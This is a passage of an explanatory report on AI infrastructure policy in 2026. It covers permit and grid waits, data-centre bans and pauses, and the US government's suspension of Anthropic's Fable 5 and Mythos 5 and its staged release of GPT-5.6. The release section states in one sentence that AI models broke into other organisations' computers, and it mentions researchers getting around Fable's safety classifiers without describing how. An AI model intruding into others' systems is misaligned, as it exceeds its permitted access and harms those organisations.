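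The most detailed rules so far concern PJM, which runs the largest American grid and serves northern Virginia. FERC requires PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres that sit beside a power plant and agree to limit how much they draw from the grid (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). A developer that accepts cuts at busy times may not have to wait for every grid upgrade. But in October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for other large users. PJM wanted to be able to cut their power if they hadn't brought matching new generation, and FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

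BAAJA requires data centres to pay the extra costs they cause, and utilities must get financial guarantees from new data centres before building infrastructure to serve them. This adds expense but could shorten the connection queue if speculative projects drop out. The act also recognises that states can make a connection conditional on new generation or on limits to how much power the customer draws. Developers will therefore still face different rules from state to state, and in some places a pause on new data centres.

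### Gas plants and air permits

A data-centre developer can avoid much of the grid queue by generating its own power, usually with gas. The air permit this requires commonly takes about a year, but turbine manufacturers have several years of orders to fill. GE Vernova, one of the largest, expected to have about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations by the end of 2025 and planned to be making about 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate, it would need about four years to clear that backlog. For most large gas plants, the turbine takes longer than the permit. Smaller engines and fuel cells arrive sooner, so the permit matters more for developers that use them.

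Some developers start operating before they have a permit. In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without an air permit. The company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, but environmental groups said the exemption did not apply. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines, about six months after the company applied. By then the data centre had been training AI models for a year.

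The EPA is trying to let companies start more work before they have an air permit. Its older guidance often prohibited permanent work such as foundations and underground pipes. In September 2025 it agreed with officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC has its factories, that a company could build the core and shell of a building before getting a permit, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”* (2026). In May 2026 it proposed a rule that would broaden this policy. It had apparently not finalized the rule by early December.

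Under the proposal, a developer could clear the site, lay some foundations and build offices while officials considered the permit, but couldn't install the turbines. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposal Aims to Clarify Scope of Construction Activities*, the exemption wouldn't cover foundations and walls with features specifically designed for polluting equipment. That could limit the exemption's value for chip factories, whose buildings are full of custom pipes and ducts. Many states would also have to change their own rules first. A developer who started early would risk the agency refusing the permit or requiring a different design.

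If a shell takes a year to build, starting it early could cut most of a one-year permit wait from the total time, even if officials worked no faster. Another EPA rule, in force since 26 October, makes it harder for opponents to use a plant's later operating permit to reopen decisions in its construction permit, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?*. This should make delays after construction less likely, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the construction permit.

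### Nuclear licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to license every new commercial reactor, but construction can take much longer than licensing. The owners of the most recent large American reactors, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024, so construction took about three times as long as licensing.

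Recent reviews have been quicker. TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC finished its safety review in December 2025. In June 2024, during the review, the company started work on the parts of the site that don't involve nuclear safety. To run the reactor, it also needs an operating licence, which it can apply for while it builds.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In July 2026 the agency proposed to narrow its environmental reviews and exempt more decisions from them. BAAJA has a similar aim, as National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* explains. As introduced, the bill would generally have left a licence in force while the NRC corrected a faulty environmental review, making lawsuits less likely to stop construction. It might also have removed environmental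 objections from the NRC's own hearings.

These changes could save a year or two for a reactor that takes at least five years to build, so they will hardly affect AI's power supply before the 2030s. Restarting a closed reactor is faster. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, asked for the first approvals in September 2023 and got the main ones in July 2025. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

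China builds reactors faster, often in five or six years, and its State Council approves about ten a year. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, most of it solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Solar and wind farms don't run all the time, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller. Even so, Chinese AI developers are more likely to run short of chips than of power.

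### Which wait is longest

The table compares the main waits for each type of project. The times are approximate and come from different years.

| Project | Permission | Waits outside a regulator's control | What can run side by side | Usually the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip factory without a major environmental review | Air permit, 12 to 18 months for some large projects | Construction and equipment, about three years; lithography machines, 12 to 18 months | Machine orders and construction | Construction |
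| US chip factory with wetlands or a federal subsidy | Reviews and permits, up to about three years for Micron in New York | Construction, about four years for Micron | Reviews by different agencies; little construction | Construction, with the reviews close behind |
| Data centre on the grid | Grid study under regulated rules | New lines and substations; transformers, about two and a half years | Building the data centre and upgrading the grid | Grid connection, up to seven years in northern Virginia |
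| Data centre with its own large gas plant | Air permit, about a year | Turbine, about four years for a new order | Permit and turbine order | Turbine |
| New nuclear reactor | Construction permit or licence, under two years to four years | Construction, from five to more than eleven years | Site preparation and the first review | Construction |

Under these conditions, faster permits would help most with long power lines and with chip factories on difficult sites. Halving the permit time for a gas plant might not get it finished any sooner.

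Permits would take up a larger share of the total time if AI and robots made building much faster. If they could build and equip a chip factory in six months, an air permit that still took a year would make up two-thirds of the total time, compared with about a quarter when construction takes three years. The first factories might avoid this wait by using land where a company already had permits for several buildings. Once those sites were full, each doubling of production would need new sites, and the permit would become the main limit on the chip production loop unless governments changed the rules or companies built elsewhere.

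### What permit records leave out

Permit records cover only projects for which someone applied. A chipmaker that expects a long fight in California may never propose a factory there. The applications that are filed come from companies that chose easier sites, which can make permitting look faster than it is. If Intel had carried out its threat to move production from Oregon, the state's records would have shown fewer applications, not longer waits.

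The records also start too late to include the time spent preparing an application. NuScale, which designs small reactors, began talking to the NRC in 2008 but didn't submit its first design for approval until the end of 2016. It spent more than $500 million preparing the application, though much of that paid for engineering it would have needed anyway. The NRC then approved the design in less than four years, but that figure leaves out eight years of preparation. Legal deadlines can make this worse, because an agency that must decide within a year may ask for more studies before it accepts an application as complete.

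A long wait can also be partly a company's own choice. A developer may keep a place in the grid queue while it looks for customers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was promoting BAAJA when he said in December 2026 that permitting was holding up more than $1 trillion of projects with funding lined up. His figure doesn't show how many of those projects had the workers, turbines and transformers to start immediately.

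## How much data-centre capacity the bans and pauses of 2026 held back

The data-centre bans and pauses of 2026 appear to have delayed only a few gigawatts of capacity in the United States, where companies will probably add about 30 gigawatts a year from 2027. Some figures published after the November elections were more than 50 times as large because they covered every project planned in states where a pause might apply, including many that would not have gone ahead anyway. The pauses that governors-elect have promised for early 2027 could delay more capacity and hurt some AI developers much more than others.

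### Who can stop a data centre

A large data centre usually needs permission from several authorities, and any of them can hold it up. The city or county decides through zoning whether a data centre can be built on a particular site, and it can reject the plan or put off the vote. Effingham County in Georgia put off its vote on a 3.2-gigawatt project for OpenAI on election night, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects.

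The state environmental agency issues air permits for generators and stormwater permits for runoff from building sites. The stormwater permit is usually quick and cheap, but a developer can't clear the land without it. The grid operator or local utility then has to approve the connection, under rules set by a state or federal regulator.

Other state bodies can block infrastructure that a data centre depends on. New Mexico's regulators stopped a gas pipeline that would have supplied Project Jupiter, a campus Oracle is developing for OpenAI. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially if events outside its control delay or end a project.

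A governor normally can't overrule a zoning board, but can direct state agencies and often appoints their heads, so a single order can stop permits across a whole state. The governor can lift it just as quickly. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop new data-centre construction nationwide until AI safety legislation passed, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical one in June. Neither had become law by early December.

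### Local bans

Local opposition grew quickly in 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter, about as many as in all of 2025, according to a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch cited in EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. Seattle's council voted unanimously on 9 June to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* lists at least 42 communities, including Seattle, that passed a ban between 2 June and 29 July. Iceotope sells cooling equipment for data centres and describes its list as incomplete.

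By October there were more than 300 local bans, most of them temporary. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with a ban, but the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one and found that only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online across the US in 2027.

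The bans did so little because most of them didn't cover the developer's site, didn't cover a permit it still needed, or ended too soon to delay it. A county's ban may not apply inside a city's limits, for example. A freeze on new zoning applications doesn't affect a developer that already has its zoning, and a six-month ban may end before the developer needs the permit. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that developers have also gone to court, and that several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their bans as a result.

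### New York's order of 14 July

New York was the first state to impose a pause. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains.

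The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also exempts projects whose applications were complete by 14 July and projects that need only local approval. By May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, but the order can delay only the projects that still needed a state permit.

A developer could also build just below the 50-megawatt threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 50-megawatt site can run about 35,000 H100s. Working at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three months, enough to train a model covered by California's SB 53. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order.

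### The Texas pauses

A pause in Texas matters more because companies plan to build far more there. At the end of 2024, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, for 63 gigawatts. By June 2026 they had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of it was for data centres. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) notes that developers routinely apply at several sites for one project, often before they have a customer. McEntush works for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI. The chairman of the state's utility regulator also doubts the total, and said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

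On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and stopped new approvals until it was finished. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use. The order didn't apply to El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid, or to projects that would generate all their own power, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

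Abbott closed most of that gap on 21 September, when he told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits for any data-centre project. A few days later the agency still sent out preliminary approvals for three gas plants that would power data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites. The groups also found that some construction permits were still being issued. The agency said it had suspended those permits, and it then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

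On 3 November Abbott unexpectedly lost his re-election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the projects' local effects. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The permit pause had lasted eight weeks.

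The first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, the company's launch site. Archer's *Texas Regulators Clear 2,582-MW Gas Plant to Power Abilene's Massive AI Campus* reports that regulators also approved a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for a campus near Abilene. The campus is part of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and Oracle. The plant's capacity is greater than all the capacity SemiAnalysis expected the local bans to delay.

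The pause on grid connections was still in force in early December. On 3 December ERCOT said that 95% of the projects had responded to its audit and that it planned to finish by 10 December, a week before the utility regulator was due to discuss the audit. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). If ERCOT finds requests with no real project behind them, the audit could eventually shorten the wait for everyone else.

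### The elections and the promised pauses

After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause. Hinojosa wants one in Texas from 19 January 2027, when she takes office, until the legislature passes new protections. The legislative session ends on 31 May, and Republicans still control the state Senate, so the length of the pause depends partly on her opponents. They may want to make a deal to end it, or to let it continue so that she takes the blame for the delay.

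Plans in other states are less definite. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised an executive order on her first day. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a pause until data centres meet conditions such as using union labour and paying all their utility costs, but she hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order. Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction in Georgia. None of the new governors campaigned for a permanent ban, according to Cleanview.

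Local votes went heavily against data centres. The side that wanted limits won at least 36 of 41 local elections by Cleanview's count, and 44 of 45 by that of the energy analyst Ian Nieboer (Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*). In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% of voters backed a measure aimed at a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus, and voters also removed the mayor from office. Cleanview estimates that the local votes directly affect at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. The effect may be larger if officials elsewhere decide that they could lose their jobs for approving a data centre.

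### Why the counts are so far apart

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause | 158.6 gigawatts, 41% of planned US capacity |
| Orennia | Planned capacity facing new risk after the elections | 191 gigawatts |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity that a new Texas permit pause would delay by three months or more, if it lasted until September 2027 | About 3 gigawatts |
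| SemiAnalysis | Capacity that bans are likely to delay, leaving out the Texas permit pause | About 2.3 gigawatts |

Cleanview's figure includes all the planned capacity in the nine states, whether or not a project is likely to go ahead or still needs a permit, so it is the most that a pause could affect. Texas alone accounts for 88.4 gigawatts. Cleanview says that the election results don't mean the end of the data-centre boom, and that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide is less exposed. The estimate by Orennia, an energy analytics firm, also starts from planned capacity, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

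In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the research company Rystad Energy tries to estimate how much data-centre capacity will be late. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027 to 2030. Rystad weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply, gives speculative ones little or no weight, and expects 121 gigawatts. Only 16% of that, or about 19 gigawatts, still needs approval. Some of it is in states without a pause, and some would not need its permit until after the pause had ended, which leaves about 3 gigawatts that could be late.

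Suppose a developer wants to build one 1-gigawatt data centre and announces possible sites in four Texas counties. A count of announced capacity could include 4 gigawatts, while a forecast of likely capacity would include about 1 gigawatt. If the developer already had a permit for its preferred site, a new permit pause would not delay the data centre.

Other forecasters also discount announced plans. Goldman Sachs (2026) expected only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. BloombergNEF applies historical building rates to announced projects, and most new projects come from developers who have never built a data centre, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. But forecasters can discount too much. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen,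 Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), disputes a widely repeated claim that half of 2026 capacity would be late or cancelled.

All these firms sell data or research, and much of their business comes from companies that build, supply or invest in data centres. Cleanview's newsletter advertises its project tracker three times. The firms could benefit from publishing a large number, which attracts attention, or a small one, which may reassure clients who have already invested. Outsiders also can't check the project lists behind the estimates. The low figures from Rystad and SemiAnalysis are more relevant to AI progress because they measure delay. Both firms give a plausible reason for them, that most projects due soon are too far along for a ban or pause to stop.

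### What a longer pause would do

Rystad estimates that 3 gigawatts will be late nationwide if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 and agencies then take about two months to issue approvals. The estimate rises to about 7 gigawatts if agencies take six to eight months, and falls to about 1 gigawatt if Texas doesn't impose a new pause. Developers could reduce the delay by applying early for stormwater permits, so that they can clear land before Hinojosa takes office.

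In Rystad's longest case, the pauses continue for another year. More than 10 gigawatts would then be late, and the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Adding 121 gigawatts in four years means building about 30 a year, so the missing 7 gigawatts equal roughly three months of construction, and the country would reach 177 gigawatts around the end of March 2030. At that rate, the 3 gigawatts in the main case equal about five weeks.

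Slow construction holds back more capacity than the bans and pauses do. Rystad expects building delays to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. Even before most of the bans, more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Three months is about as long as it takes to train a frontier model, but the software loop would keep running during that time. Developers would have about 4% less data-centre capacity than planned at the end of 2029, and could make up for that by moving some chips from serving customers to research. Rystad assumes that companies eventually build all the delayed projects, most of them by the end of 2030. The effect would be larger if the pauses never ended.

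National totals can also hide a serious problem for one company. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned capacity is in states whose new governors backed a pause. Most of the Project Jupiter campus is already under construction, but its gas plants still lack an air permit, and Haaland has said the project would "not exist" under her. A year's delay there could help a rival whose next campus is in Indiana. The pauses might therefore affect which company leads in AI more than how quickly the best models improve.

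### Moving to another state or country

A developer that can't build in Texas can look elsewhere. Candidates who supported pauses lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. About half of the capacity that Rystad expects but developers haven't started building is in states where neither the utility regulator nor the permit rules have changed. Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana have the most of it.

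Moving is cheapest before construction begins. Nieboer's firm, Enverus, estimates that leaving a finished site idle for a year with its chips delivered costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of computing capacity. Waiting before construction costs less than $1 million. He therefore expects developers to secure more spare sites, which would lengthen the queue for grid connections even if they built no more data centres. A new site also needs its own place in that queue, so a developer could lose more time by moving than by waiting for a short pause to end.

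Other countries have restrictions too. Norway has cheap hydropower, but data centres have asked for about 34 gigawatts there, more than the country's peak demand. On 9 November the national grid operator stopped reserving capacity for new data centres until at least August 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom*. In October Finland ordered Google to halt work at two sites after contractors cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without an environmental assessment. Google had announced the €13 billion investment less than a month earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Forest Majeure* (2026).

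Malaysia seems more welcoming. The day after the American elections, Google announced plans to invest $15 billion there. American companies are also largely exempt from the new licence requirement for sending advanced chips to the country. A pause in Texas could therefore shift computing power abroad without reducing the amount available to American developers.

### On-site power and computing in orbit

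A data centre that generates its own power can avoid a pause on grid connections, but not a pause on environmental permits, because it needs an air permit for its generators and a stormwater permit for its building site. About half of the planned capacity in Texas would come from data centres with at least some power of their own, usually from gas. Abbott's August order paused grid connections, so it did not affect data centres that were fully independent of the grid. His September order paused environmental permits and stopped those data centres too.

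Developers that already have air permits are in a much stronger position. American Action Forum's *AI Data Center Power Surge* reports that in January 2026 Texas approved up to 7.7 gigawatts of gas turbines for a private grid at GW Ranch. Across the state, data-centre projects have permits for about 24 gigawatts of on-site gas power. The Crude Life's *Texas Restarts Data Center Permitting* reports that another 38 applications were pending when the pause ended, and that Cleanview estimated the state could approve a further 6 to 10 gigawatts before Hinojosa takes office. Many of these projects still have to wait years for turbines, so a permit issued in December 2026 could be useful long after a new pause has ended.

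Computing in orbit would avoid zoning boards and local grids. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is developing data centres in space, wrote after the elections that they were "looking pretty appealing right now". But orbital data centres would be a poor way to make up for a pause of a year or two. The solar arrays on the International Space Station produce at most about a quarter of a megawatt, and replacing the 3 gigawatts in Rystad's main case would take roughly 12,000 times that. The chips also need large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry their heat away. An American company would still need a launch licence from the FAA and permission from the FCC for the satellites' radio links.

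### Cost rules that outlast the pauses

Rystad argues that the lasting change is the price of reserving power. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require large data centres to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus. Similar rules already apply in states with more than half of the country's planned capacity, and pending or promised ones would raise the share to about three-quarters. These rules have support from both parties, so they are less likely than a governor's order to disappear after an election.

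Under most of these contracts, a customer must pay even if it never uses the power. Eight of the ten contracts that Enverus compared charge for 70% to 90% of the agreed demand over 10 to 20 years. A Texas law from 2025 also makes applicants prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

These rules burden speculative developers most, who would have to commit for many years before they had a customer. A leading AI company can afford them more easily. A 1-gigawatt AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars including chips, so $1.5 billion in collateral adds only a few per cent to the money the company must raise, and it gets the collateral back if it meets its commitments.

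Some rules limit when a data centre can use power. In May 2026 Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on condition that it could cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator, ERCOT. A developer can save a training run partway through and resume it later, so an occasional interruption delays the run by hours rather than months.

The pauses are also connected to the cost rules. Mondaq notes that many governments use a pause to give themselves time to write permanent rules, and Hinojosa, Haaland and Acton have all tied their pauses to new protections. If the three succeed, developers in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio will still be paying for those protections long after making up the few months of lost construction.

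## The US interventions in model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market for 19 days, although no statute required a licence to release an AI model. About two weeks after the shutdown began, the government persuaded OpenAI to offer its next model only to approved customers at first. The two interventions delayed releases by weeks. There is no good evidence that they delayed the training of new models, although the order against Anthropic also restricted some of Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves paused some training in August and September, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

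### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might include power companies or banks that need to repair their software before attackers can use the model.

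The public may wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but no better than its predecessor at hacking would fall outside the review. However, both skills depend on programming and may well improve together.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the government defined covered models too narrowly.

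### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The US government helped test the safeguards before the launch.

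At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter did not mention cybersecurity, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials and press reports. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier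 AI model disappear* reports that another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had found only minor flaws and produced only one demonstration of how to exploit one. It gave the same task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new frontier releases.

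Those were the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. It had just filed confidentially to list its shares, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). But the government's letter contained no technical evidence to weigh against the tests.

During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for government testing. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treats the outcome as a truce that settled little about future policy.

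### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the letter to Anthropic did not get, or need, the review by other departments that licence applications go through.

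The licence requirement covered people who were neither US citizens nor US permanent residents, wherever they lived. It applied to a Canadian programmer working in San Francisco without permanent residency, as well as to one in Toronto.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had built the models into their own tools, so one account could serve hundreds of employees from different countries. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that even an automated program that sends requests to a controlled model could put a company in breach. Anthropic could be sure of complying by that evening only by cutting off every user.

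The company later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to Mondaq. If it can sort users by nationality, a similar order in the future might block only foreigners.

It's not clear that the order was lawful. Export rules apply inside the United States when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner, but someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though an expert could recover some of the source code from it. The department might answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused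 Chinese companies of doing this.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, and strongest for the weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who work with them, and the public would have kept its access.

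Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Four members of the House, two from each party, had meanwhile asked the department for its legal basis, its evidence and its conditions for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). One of them was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

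### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. Altman said this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement, but the company accepted it. Press reports describe a request from the administration rather than a legal order.

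*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restricted stage lasted two weeks. By early August roughly 100 organisations had approved access under the informal review process, but the government had not published how it chose them.

The episode made it less likely that the government had simply been punishing Anthropic. There was reason to suspect this, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. OpenAI, however, only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that its customers were already using.

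### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration had finished the framework for voluntary reviews by 3 August, when an official confirmed its completion without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had been able to read the framework, but that the government had mostly left out developers of open-source models. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

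The time limit is also unclear. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 review did not establish when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out. She proposes a maximum period after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. A developer could then at least plan its launch around that maximum.

It is hard to tell how long government reviews of models took, even after the framework was complete. The executive order doesn't require the government to publish which models it examined or what it decided, and the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, according to its launch announcement. The limited release could reflect a government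 review, but OpenAI had its own reason for caution, because it had just rated Astra as its first model with a critical level of cyber risk.

### Whether this is a licensing system

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Conner and Lee, 2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. Transformer also considers it licensing, and calls it the worst kind because the government acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. The administration points to the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

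For the 18 days the export order was in force, Anthropic legally needed a licence to give foreigners access. The August framework doesn't require approval, so a developer can lawfully decline the review and release its model. But declining would be risky. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary route.

Cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that a company will be protected from intervention either, as Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch. In China, a company knows it can't open a chatbot to the public until regulators accept its filing, whereas an American company may not know whether its model is covered and can't be sure the government won't withdraw it later. That uncertainty could make companies more cautious than a stricter rule with a clear deadline would.

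Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent process. It has given members of Congress a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### What happened to training and internal use

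The export order named two finished models and did not restrict training new ones. Anthropic trained its new classifier during the shutdown, though this is a far smaller job than training a frontier model. It also released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, at the end of June while Fable was still unavailable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Sonnet 5 had probably finished most of its training before the order, so its release shows only that Anthropic could still complete and launch other models.

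The order affected internal use more directly because it explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. An American researcher could still use Fable to write training code, but a German colleague without permanent residence needed a licence to do so. No American AI law in force requires this kind of approval for a developer's own research.

How much this slowed Anthropic's work is unknown. The company had not commented on its foreign employees' internal access by 18 June, according to Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out*. Those employees could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the newer model's improvements over it.

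A longer order could do more damage. Rozenshtein notes that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and eventually make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. But chipmakers and defence contractors, which have worked under similar rules for decades, write technology control plans that set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security argues that AI developers should do the same, so that most staff can keep working and only a few cases need a licence. A developer with such a plan ready would lose less research time to another order.

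### Whether release reviews slow development

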